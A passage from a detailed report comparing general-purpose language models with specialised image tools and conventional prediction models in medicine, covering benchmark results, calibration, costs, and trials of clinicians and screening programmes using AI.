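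Toma and Yusupov recommend validated single-task tools over language models for reading images. They base this partly on a comparison in which Hong and colleagues gave five multimodal language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same head CT. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. That error could be disastrous, because doctors who believed it would withhold clot-dissolving treatment that the patient might need. The comparison shows that such an error can happen and that the models can disagree, but a single image isn't enough to estimate any model's error rate. The comparison also didn't test a single-task tool, so it can't show that one would have done better.

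The strongest argument for general models is coverage. Toma and Yusupov themselves estimate that covering every diagnosis in detail would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers, and that cleared devices cover less than 1% of this. The estimate is probably too high for practical purposes, because it counts a separate classifier for each variation in severity, patient group and equipment, and because one model can detect many diseases.

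SuG is a CT model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several Chinese hospitals. In *Super-Generalist*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained it on radiology reports and on scans in which experts had outlined organs and tumors. On abdominal CT, its average AUROC across 54 diseases was 0.901, compared with 0.849 for the best model that learned without the outlines. It also beat single-task models on several tumor tests. These results come from the model's makers, but they suggest that a broad model can be accurate if it learns from detailed marks on the images. SuG also calculates a score for each disease, so a hospital could still set its own thresholds.

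### One medical model on seven kinds of test

MedGemma 1.5 is a small model that Google trained on medical images and text. Its developers compared it with Gemini 3, Google's much larger general-purpose model at the time. All the figures in this table come from Google, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Measure | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, 18 conditions | F1 | 26.9 | 8.5 | Not tested |
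| Head, chest and abdominal CT, 7 conditions | Accuracy | 61.1% | 62.9% | 61.0% |
| Brain, knee and abdominal MRI, 7 conditions | Accuracy | 64.7% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), 5 conditions | F1 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 73.5% | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| Retinal photographs | Accuracy | 76.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Microscope images of tissue | Accuracy | 70.0% | 59.3% | 59.1% |

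On chest CT, MedGemma's F1 score is three times Gemini's, but both are poor. F1 does not count cases where a program correctly rules out a disease. If 20% of patients have a condition, a program that flagged it in every patient would get an F1 of 33.

On the second CT test, the two kinds of model scored almost the same. Half the scans had the condition in question, so guessing would get 50% right, and no model got more than 63%. The models also received the patient's history with the images, so even that small margin over guessing may not come from reading the scan.

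Medical training helped most on retinal photographs and microscope images, which look little like everyday pictures. MedGemma had an advantage there because its training included images from similar sources, though not the test images. But Gemini 3 Pro beat MedGemma by more than ten points on skin photographs. One likely reason is that general-purpose models have learned from huge numbers of ordinary photographs, many of which show skin.

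A buyer who relied on medical exam scores would have chosen the weaker of these two models for reading retinal photographs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.1% on MedQA and MedGemma scored 69.1%, but MedGemma did 13 points better on the retinal photographs.

### Wound photographs

General-purpose models also did better on photographs of wounds. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*, Xue, Quadri and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 questions about each of 20 wounds, such as whether infection was a concern and which dressing to use. They compared the answers with those of a panel of wound-care experts.

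| Model | Type | Correct answers out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General-purpose, commercial | 72.5% |
| Claude | General-purpose, commercial | 62.1% |
| HuluMed | Medical, open | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 | General-purpose, open | 33.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical, open | 25.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical, open | 17.5% |

Google built MedGemma from Gemma, so the medical training did not help on this test and may have done harm. But the lowest scores probably reflect the format of the answers more than the ability to read images. Five questions were yes-or-no and two had three options, so guessing on those seven alone would earn about a quarter of the total marks. MedGemma 27B scored less than that because it often did not answer directly.

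The scoring was also the reverse of RadLE's. Xue and colleagues marked any hedged answer as wrong, and Claude lost many points because its answers often gave the right course but added conditions. For instance, an answer that imaging could be considered depending on clinical signs got no credit, though some surgeons would prefer it to a flat no.

The two commercial models' lead is too large for these problems to explain, but the study covers only 20 wounds. Twelve answers about the same wound aren't independent, so the 240 graded answers are weaker evidence than 240 independent ones would be.

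### Mammograms from unfamiliar hospitals

Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will work at another hospital either. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, tested 15 image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using mammograms from one dataset, then tested the two together on mammograms from other datasets. The study used 15 datasets from 12 countries.

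The three tasks were to estimate breast density, predict the radiologist's rating of how suspicious the exam looked, and detect cancer. The table gives the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets for four of the encoders.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Density | Suspicion rating | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.865 | 0.646 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with text | 0.846 | 0.688 | 0.714 |
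| DINOv3 | Ordinary images | 0.848 | 0.635 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | Ordinary images, then mammograms | 0.853 | 0.601 | 0.626 |

MaMA was best for density and cancer, and Mammo-FM was best for the suspicion rating. DINOv3, which was not specially trained on mammograms, beat several encoders that were. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it further on mammograms from a single dataset, it improved slightly on density but got worse on the other two tasks. The two leading encoders were trained on mammograms paired with text, which may have helped them learn features that matter to radiologists.

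The best cancer result, 0.718, is too low for screening, but it doesn't measure the performance of the products that hospitals buy. The simple classifier was trained on fewer than 300 exams with cancer, and the datasets defined cancer differently. Purpose-built mammography AI has done far better, and in a large Swedish trial it helped radiologists find more cancers.

The density results show that figures from a single hospital can overstate how well a model will perform at others. Many of the encoders had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95 on new images from the dataset used for training. Across all 15 encoders, the average AUROC was 0.092 lower on images from elsewhere.

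### Chest X-ray reports

A model built for radiology beat a general-purpose one at writing full reports, a broader task than detecting one finding. In a 2026 study in the American Journal of Roentgenology, radiologists from Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital compared reports by several models. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. They work for Harrison.ai, which makes the winning model, Harrison.Rad 1.

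Every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1, choosing its report between 39.2% and 66.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 came last, at 5.7% to 9.4%. Harrison.Rad 1 also had the lowest rate of hallucinations, or invented content, at 5.7%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.5. Two other radiology systems, MAIRA-2 (19.3%) and MedRAX (53.8%), had higher rates than Gemini. Readers still chose Gemini's reports least often, so they must have been judging more than invented content, possibly including whether a report left out an important finding.

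In a separate evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, reviewers rated 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. Since the reviewers rejected about a fifth of the radiologists' reports, 100% isn't a realistic target. No regulator has cleared Harrison.Rad 1 or its successor for use on patients.

A readable report can also leave out a dangerous finding. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six models on 247 X-rays, 154 of which showed a single lung nodule. The models missed most of the nodules, which averaged 17.3 millimeters across. The testers asked five of the six models for a concise report without mentioning nodules. Those models might have found more if asked to look for them, but a radiologist who wants a draft report doesn't know in advance what to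 ask about. The test also used small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

### Finding a lesion and working with it

Two studies suggest that language models have more trouble finding an abnormality than dealing with it afterward. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models control of the kind of software radiologists use to view scans. The models could scroll through slices, adjust the contrast, outline a lesion and write a report.

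When the models had to find a lesion on a chest CT and outline it themselves, they scored between 0% and 25% on the result. Their scores rose to between 69% and 100% when a simulated detector identified and located the lesion for them. Even when the models failed, they had operated the software well, scoring at least 89% on that part.

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that, for now, a specialized model should find the abnormality and a language model should manage the steps around it. This is a sensible design, but the combination can't be better than its detector. If a real detector found 90% of lesions and the language model then handled 90% of those correctly, the pair would succeed on 81% of all lesions.

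In the second study, published in Radiology in August 2026, researchers gave a model experts' written descriptions of chest images. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 76%, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Some of that gain came from the experts, because deciding which features to describe is part of making a diagnosis. Even so, the gain suggests that the model had much of the medical knowledge it needed but often failed to get the facts from the image.

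### Modality, task or the age of the model?

Some of these differences depend on the type of image. Many multimodal models can process a CT scan only after some slices and detail are removed, while a photograph of a wound needs almost no conversion. It is harder to tell whether general-purpose models are better at diagnosis on one type of scan than on another. In the first version of the benchmark, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, GPT-5 scored 45% on MRI, 31% on X-rays and 22% on CT (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). But there were only 13 MRI cases and 24 CT cases, so the gap could be due to chance. The radiologists also did best on MRI, at 98%, so those cases may have been easier.

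Other differences appear even within the same modality, so they must come from the task. The best mammogram encoder for breast density was not the best for predicting suspicion ratings. ABRA's models went from near failure to success on the same kind of chest CT once they no longer had to find the lesion. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one CT task will do well on another.

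The model's age matters most for general-purpose products. On RadLE's first 50 cases, radiologists scored 83% in 2025, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. The RadLE team kept the cases private and ran Gemini 3 Pro on them about three months later. The new model scored 51% through its website and averaged 57% over three runs through its API, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

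The claim in that title is less certain than the rise, because it relies on an overall score of 45% for the trainees. Their published scores on CT, MRI and X-rays average about 56%. If the higher figure is right, Gemini 3 Pro was roughly level with the trainees.

Gemini 3 Pro trailed radiologists by at least 26 points on the first version of RadLE but comes close to their accuracy on RadLE 2.0. Because the model is the same, most of that change must come from the new cases, the new panel or the way the team ran the test. Comparing the two versions therefore overstates the models' progress, which only results on the same cases can measure fairly.

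Many of the discouraging studies of general-purpose models are out of date. The collapsed-lung study used GPT-4o, and the comparison of X-ray reports used Gemini 2.5. Hospitals have good reason to expect higher accuracy from these models' successors, but less reason to trust their stated confidence, since even the leading models in RadLE 2.0 often gave wrong diagnoses when they should have left the case to a radiologist.

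## When is a conventional prediction model the better choice?

A conventional model is usually the better choice for predicting an outcome from a table of patient data if the hospital has recorded outcomes for enough similar patients. Language models are better at finding facts in free text, and their predictions can be competitive when there are few past cases. They also predict about as well as conventional models when developers train them on recorded outcomes, which suggests that this training matters more than the type of model.

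### What past outcomes teach a model

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, a day after admission, which patients will die before they go home. A logistic regression calculates the risk from a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of death, and the x values are patient data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Software chooses the weights b that make the recorded outcomes of past patients as likely as possible. The constant b₀ adjusts the predictions to the hospital's own death rate. A gradient-boosted tree model learns from the same outcomes and can also capture combinations, for example that low blood pressure is more dangerous when lactate is high.

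Hospital records already show which patients died or came back, so a conventional model can be trained on those outcomes. A language model prompted with one patient's table doesn't have them. It may have learned from medical texts that high lactate is a bad sign, which helps it rank patients by risk, but those texts don't show how many patients with such results die at that hospital. The language models tested in MedHELM also did poorly on medical calculations.

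Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) show in *MedJev* that a language model can rank patients well by risk and still greatly overestimate the risk itself. MedJev is a small language model that runs on a laptop and returns a probability instead of prose. The team tested it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. For deaths in hospital, its AUROC, a measure of ranking, was 0.926, against 0.902 for XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, and the difference could be due to chance. But MedJev's average predicted risk was 31%, about 12 times the actual death rate of 2.6%.

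A hospital can correct much of this without retraining the model. Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each prediction, log(p / (1 − p)), by one number and adds another, both fitted to local outcomes. If the multiplier is 1 and the added number is −2.8, a predicted risk of 31% becomes 2.7% and a risk of 80% becomes 20%. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

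Recalibration with outcomes from 50 patients reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, from 0.286 to about 0.03. But 50 patients would include only about one death, and a tool that gave everyone a risk of zero would have an error of only 0.026. In the main analysis, recalibration reduced the error to 0.007, which is a real improvement.

The comparison may also have favored MedJev. XGBoost learned from at most 1,000 admissions, of which about 22 would have ended in death, although more than 265,000 were available for training. Lee and colleagues had adapted MedJev using notes from the same hospital. But Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose model MedJev is built on, scored 0.899 without that adaptation, so a language model can clearly rank patients by their risk of death.

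MedJev did less well at predicting what the hospital would do. It scored 0.745 at predicting at triage whether an emergency patient would be admitted, while XGBoost scored 0.809. XGBoost needed only about 200 past visits to match MedJev. A likely reason is that the risk of death depends largely on physiology, which medical texts describe, while admission also depends on local habits and free beds.

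### Fifteen language models against six conventional ones

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025), the broadest direct comparison, tested 15 language models and six conventional ones on seven outcomes, using MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. The inputs included diagnoses and procedures, drugs given in the first 24 hours, and 115 vital signs and laboratory results. The conventional models were trained on data from 6,600 patients. The language models received each patient's data as a written description.

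The table shows the best AUROC of each kind on five of the outcomes in MIMIC-III.

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Best conventional model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.909 (XGBoost) | 0.870 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.733 (logistic regression) | 0.523 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 46.9% | 0.823 (random forest) | 0.689 (Qwen3-235b) |
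| Hospital stay over 14 days | 29.1% | 0.855 (logistic regression) | 0.712 (Gemini 2 Pro) |
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 69.5% | 0.734 (support vector machine) | 0.646 (Gemini 2 Flash) |

The best language model predicted readmission barely better than chance, and most of the others did worse. Plain logistic regression beat all 15 language models by a wide margin.

A language model outperformed the conventional models in only one comparison. Gemini 2 Flash had the highest AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) for predicting early admission to intensive care. AUPRC summarizes the share of a tool's flags that are correct as it catches more of the cases. Unlike the AUROC, its value for random guessing equals the share of patients with the outcome, which was about 0.70 here. Gemini scored 0.854 and the best conventional model scored 0.847, a gap that could be due to chance with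 600 test patients. A conventional model had a higher AUROC than Gemini for the same outcome.

The conventional models ran on their default settings, so an experienced analyst could probably have widened their lead. But the language models are now old, and both datasets come from one hospital. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, an earlier study that included a second hospital, reached the same conclusion about GPT-4. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gradient-boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.629 for GPT-4.

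### Newer models

GPT-5 has narrowed the gap with conventional prediction models but not closed it. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and fully trained conventional models on the same tables from MIMIC-IV. In predicting death, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.943 for AdaCare, the best specialized network. In predicting readmission, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.825 for the best specialized network.

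The order reversed when the conventional models were trained on only ten patients. AdaCare's score for predicting deaths fell to 0.800, while GPT-4o reached 0.860 with a carefully written prompt and some examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest using language models for new or rare diseases, where a hospital has few past cases. The suggestion is sensible, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the 200 test patients included only 17 deaths and a six-point difference could easily be chance. Ten cases is also an extreme shortage, and most hospitals could collect 200.

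Repeated measurements are especially hard for a general-purpose model. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with GRU-D, a neural network designed for measurements taken at irregular intervals. GPT-5.1's AUPRC was 7 points lower on one set of intensive-care data and 47 points lower on another. A buyer who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated the risk of choosing GPT-5.1 for the second task.

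A language model can, however, be well calibrated without special training. GPT-5 had a calibration error of only 0.042 in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026). Calibration can therefore vary as much as accuracy from task to task. Buyers may struggle to find figures for it because, as *CURA* (2026) notes, most studies of clinical language models focus on how well the models separate high-risk from low-risk patients and pay little attention to calibration.

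### What training on hospital records changes

Eric Oermann co-authored the Nature Medicine study that favored general-purpose models and also worked on a study of predictions that had a very different result. In that second study, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of NYU's clinical text and 627 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on notes paired with the outcomes that followed.

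The five tasks were to predict readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. All the test notes were from 2024, after the training data ended.

| Model | Training on the hospital's outcomes | Average AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, 70 billion | Yes | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
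| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | No | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Yes | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

Before fine-tuning, Lang1's predictions stayed close to chance, however many hospital notes it had been trained on. But the notes made fine-tuning more effective, as shown by a comparison with Llama, which is about the same size and was also trained on outcomes.

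DeepSeek R1 predicted deaths nearly as well as Lang1, scoring 0.942 against Lang1's 0.959, but it scored no higher than 0.711 on any other task. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models already learn the signs of approaching death from published case reports. That fits MedJev's results, and it means a vendor's mortality figure is weak evidence of how well its product would predict readmissions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't read its probabilities directly, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. On a yes-or-no question this allows only 11 risk levels, and the resulting ties make it harder to rank patients. The study also doesn't include a current commercial model or test Lang1 directly against gradient-boosted trees. For that last comparison, it relies on the group's earlier model, NYUTron. In *Health system-scale language models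 are all-purpose prediction engines*, NYUTron's AUROC was 5.4 to 14.7% higher than that of traditional models using structured data.

Other teams have also found that training on outcomes removes most of a language model's disadvantage. After such training, TRIAGE's own language model averaged an AUPRC of 57.4, slightly ahead of GRU-D at 55.5, and its calibration error fell to 0.038. Other models can also outperform gradient-boosted trees on conventional data. On MIMIC-IV, *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) reports an AUROC for hospital deaths of 0.868 for XGBoost and 0.915 for a neural network already trained on large numbers of coded patient histories. A hospital with the data and staff to train a model therefore has several much better options than sending prompts to a commercial model.

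### Models that write the prediction program

A language model can also write code that trains a conventional model on the hospital's data, instead of making the prediction itself. That model then learns from local outcomes, as any other conventional model would.

*Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* tested whether eight language models could write prediction programs, using data from three past research competitions. The programs had to predict premature birth from the bacteria in a sample, and the length of a pregnancy from molecular data. Only four models could complete any task. But the best program for each task did at least as well as the median human team, and on one task it beat the winning team. The most successful model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, is now well out of date.

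Ma and Ji (2025), in *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, had graduate students enter biomedical competitions on the website Kaggle with a language model doing most of the programming. Their entries often came close to the best human ones, especially when the model repeatedly improved its own code.

In competitions, the organizers have already prepared the data, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. In a hospital, somebody has to make sure the inputs don't reveal the outcome. When Lee and colleagues prepared their test of emergency admissions, they had to remove administrative codes and some personal details that the hospital records only for patients it admits. A program that used them would do very well in testing but fail in use, because those fields are still empty when a patient arrives. Code-writing models could make conventional tools much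 cheaper to build, but a person who knows how the hospital records its data still needs to check the inputs.

### Where language models help

The clearest case for using a language model is finding facts in free text. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested 14 language models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer. One question was whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for a rule-based program that searched for matching text.

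Simple text search is a weak baseline, and a carefully built extraction program might have done better. Still, the gap shows how often an answer depends on context, such as whether a note describes a current tumor or an old one. Models with extra medical or Finnish training had no consistent advantage over general-purpose ones.

Even the best model made clinically significant errors in about 48 of its answers (2.9%). In 16 cases it answered one wording of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on another. A doctor looking up one fact can check the note, but if the hospital uses the answers to fill a database, the mistakes may go unnoticed.

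Free text can improve predictions too. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the notes from a patient's first 24 hours in hospital and asked them to predict who would die. DeepSeek R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, both slightly better than GatorTron, an older type of language model that the team had trained on the outcomes. The study also reports a score of 0.979, but that comes from discharge summaries, which doctors write after the outcome, so it is not a forecast. The team deleted words such as "deceased", but a summary of a fatal illness contains many other clues that the patient died.

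Adding more data did not always help. GPT-5 scored 0.863 on predicting readmission from the discharge summary alone, and 0.738 when the prompt also included the patient's table. A hospital that connects a language model to the whole record should test whether the model performs better with only part of it.

A language model may also do better when the group of patients is small. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) tested Cedar, a system that cites evidence from the chart and checks its own reasoning. In 2,489 young people with type 2 diabetes, Cedar's pooled AUROC was 0.815, while trained conventional models scored between 0.656 and 0.700. Its advantage was largest for complications that doctors had seldom screened for, which left the conventional models little data to learn from. Only four of the 70,246 values it cited did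 not match the chart. The study is the strongest recent result against the general pattern, but Cedar was purpose-built, so the study doesn't show that a hospital could do as well with an ordinary prompt.

A language model can also help build a conventional prediction model. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model suggests rules for a risk score, and patient data determine which ones stay. The language model contributes medical knowledge but never assigns a risk, and clinicians can read every rule in the finished score.

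Another design turns notes into numbers that a conventional model can use. *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units* (Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues, 2025) tested this for predicting shock, a dangerous failure of blood flow. Features from three large language models did no better than features from much smaller ones. The highest AUROC, 0.75, came from logistic regression with Word2Vec, a simple technique from 2013. With only 442 patients, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the larger models, but its results are a good reason to try the simpler method first.

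### Conventional tools need evidence too

Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, included a sepsis alarm in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the tool, a form of logistic regression, on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction tool in JAMA Internal Medicine. The tool had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alarm threshold they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alarms were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

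Another problem was that the tool's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often write because they already suspect an infection. An alarm that comes after the doctor's suspicion can look accurate in stored records without giving the doctor new information. A later Michigan study, published in NEJM AI in 2024, found that the tool performed close to chance when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture.

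Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. These changes address the main criticisms, and the 2021 figures no longer apply to the product. But a model that each hospital trains for itself differs slightly between hospitals, so a good result elsewhere is less reassuring than it would be for a fixed product.

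### Cost, speed, repeatability and upkeep

A logistic regression or tree model needs little arithmetic per patient, and an ordinary server can produce thousands of predictions in seconds. MedJev takes about two seconds per record on a laptop, which is fast for a language model. A hospital that wanted a new prediction for each of 500 inpatients every 15 minutes would need 48,000 a day, which would take MedJev almost 27 hours on one laptop.

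Speed matters less when a doctor asks an occasional question about a record. The Finnish study measured how much time and graphics memory each model needed on the hospital's side.

| Model | Correct answers | Same answer when reworded | Seconds per answer | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 97.3% | 1.2–19.7 | 133–148 GB |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 97.7% | 2.7–8.9 | 57–62 GB |
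| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 94.8% | 97.0% | 18.7–153.3 | 133–148 GB |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 0.2–2.7 | 8–15 GB |
| Rule-based text search | 45.4% | 100% | Under 0.1 | Not applicable |

Qwen3 30B was as accurate as the largest models and used less than half the memory. Storing its weights less precisely, at four bits each, cut its maximum memory use to 20.5 GB and lowered its accuracy only to 94.1%. But compression is not always safe. An eight-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B got just 65.1% right, so a hospital has to test the exact version it will run.

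DeepSeek R1 Distill writes out its reasoning before it answers, which made it the slowest model in the table without making it more accurate. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, found a similar pattern when they tested five of Google's open models on medical questions. When the prompt already contained the relevant research abstract, reasoning beyond about 128 to 256 tokens lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Without any supporting text, however, forcing MedGemma 27B to reason longer raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 80.1%.

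Having models answer each question five times and taking the most common answer increased the advantage of medical training from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points, but the hospital has to pay for five answers instead of one. The questions came from exams and research abstracts, so the exact figures may not apply to patient records. For extracting facts from a note, though, a hospital has good reason to try short answers before paying for long ones.

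Training a model from scratch costs far more at the start. Jiang and colleagues estimate that training Lang1 for 30 days on 64 high-end processors cost about $180,000, excluding the cost of staff who prepared the data. A large hospital group could afford this, but it is hard to justify for a single prediction task that a tree model could learn on an ordinary computer.

Conventional prediction models are as repeatable as image classifiers. A language model is nearly as repeatable when its randomness is switched off, but a new wording can still change the answer, as it did for about 3% of questions with the best Finnish models. A model that a company runs remotely can also change when the company updates it.

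Both kinds of tool need maintenance. A conventional model can fail when a laboratory changes its codes or when treatment improves and fewer patients die. Each model predicts one outcome, so a hospital that uses ten predictions has ten models to monitor. A trained language model has an advantage here, since one version of Lang1 handled all five NYU tasks and scored only 0.4 percentage points lower on average than five separate versions. A prompted model takes less work to build, but the hospital still needs local outcomes to correct its probabilities. Lee and colleagues found that a correction fitted on one set of questions made calibration worse on another, so the hospital would have to repeat this work for each task and check it after every update.

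## Does a tool that performs well alone improve care when people use it?

A tool that performs well alone sometimes improves care when people use it. In a large Swedish trial, AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers, and in several smaller trials, software that drafts visit notes made doctors' work somewhat easier. The results for medical advice are weaker. Language models have improved clinicians' written plans, but a Kenyan trial with more than 9,000 patients found no significant benefit to the patients' health. In a British study, members of the public did no better with a chatbot than without one, although the same chatbots performed well alone.

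### Breast cancer screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI product called Transpara first scored each exam for risk. One or two radiologists then read the exam, depending on the score, and the software also helped them detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

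| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| The same, in women with extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) work out to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. That is 12% fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, and it succeeded.

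The rise in cancers found at screening is larger and harder to interpret. The figures imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI found them a year or two earlier. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavorable characteristics (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

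This trial is very good evidence for using Transpara in screening programs that already use two readers. Radiologists using it found more cancers with no more false alarms, and an interim report had shown a 44% cut in their reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026). But the trial didn't measure deaths. Its results also apply less to a US clinic, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the AI would have no second reader to replace. The trial also isn't evidence for a rival product with a similar AUROC.

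### Doctors with written cases

Most trials of language models have given doctors written cases. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomized studies that scored doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone.

| Task | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and next steps, five cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
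| Ten possible diagnoses for a difficult published case | PaLM 2, adapted by Google | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first study, using the AI closed only about a tenth of the gap between the doctors' performance and the AI's. It closed nine tenths of the gap in the second study and about half in the third. The first two studies both used GPT-4, so the strength of the model can't explain the difference between their results. But each had only five or six cases, so the particular cases may have mattered a great deal.

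The NOHARM project's randomized study used a much newer model and 100 cases. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 US generalist physicians, who each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, such as web searches and reference works. For two more they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use anything they liked, including commercial clinical assistants. Each physician worked under all three conditions, so a group of unusually good doctors couldn't distort the comparison.

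The physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below leading models working alone. Not all of them used AI when it was available. Those who did outscored those who didn't by a wider margin, but Wu and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal, since skilled doctors may be more inclined to use AI, or doctors may use it for different cases.

No patient received any of the plans. NOHARM's strict grading may also have lowered the physicians' scores, because busy people leave out advice that seems too obvious to write down.

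People with less training can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. One case was a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3% of the assisted students and none of the others identified. The written cases supplied the facts the model needed, but a trainee on a ward would have to find those facts first.

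### Health workers in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers with three years of training saw 660 patients. After each consultation, the worker wrote a care plan, received the model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician graded both plans without being told which was which.

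This design removes a weakness of most studies, in which the graders see only the notes. A reviewer who reads that a patient has a fever can't tell that the worker failed to ask about a stiff neck, but a physician who has examined the patient can.

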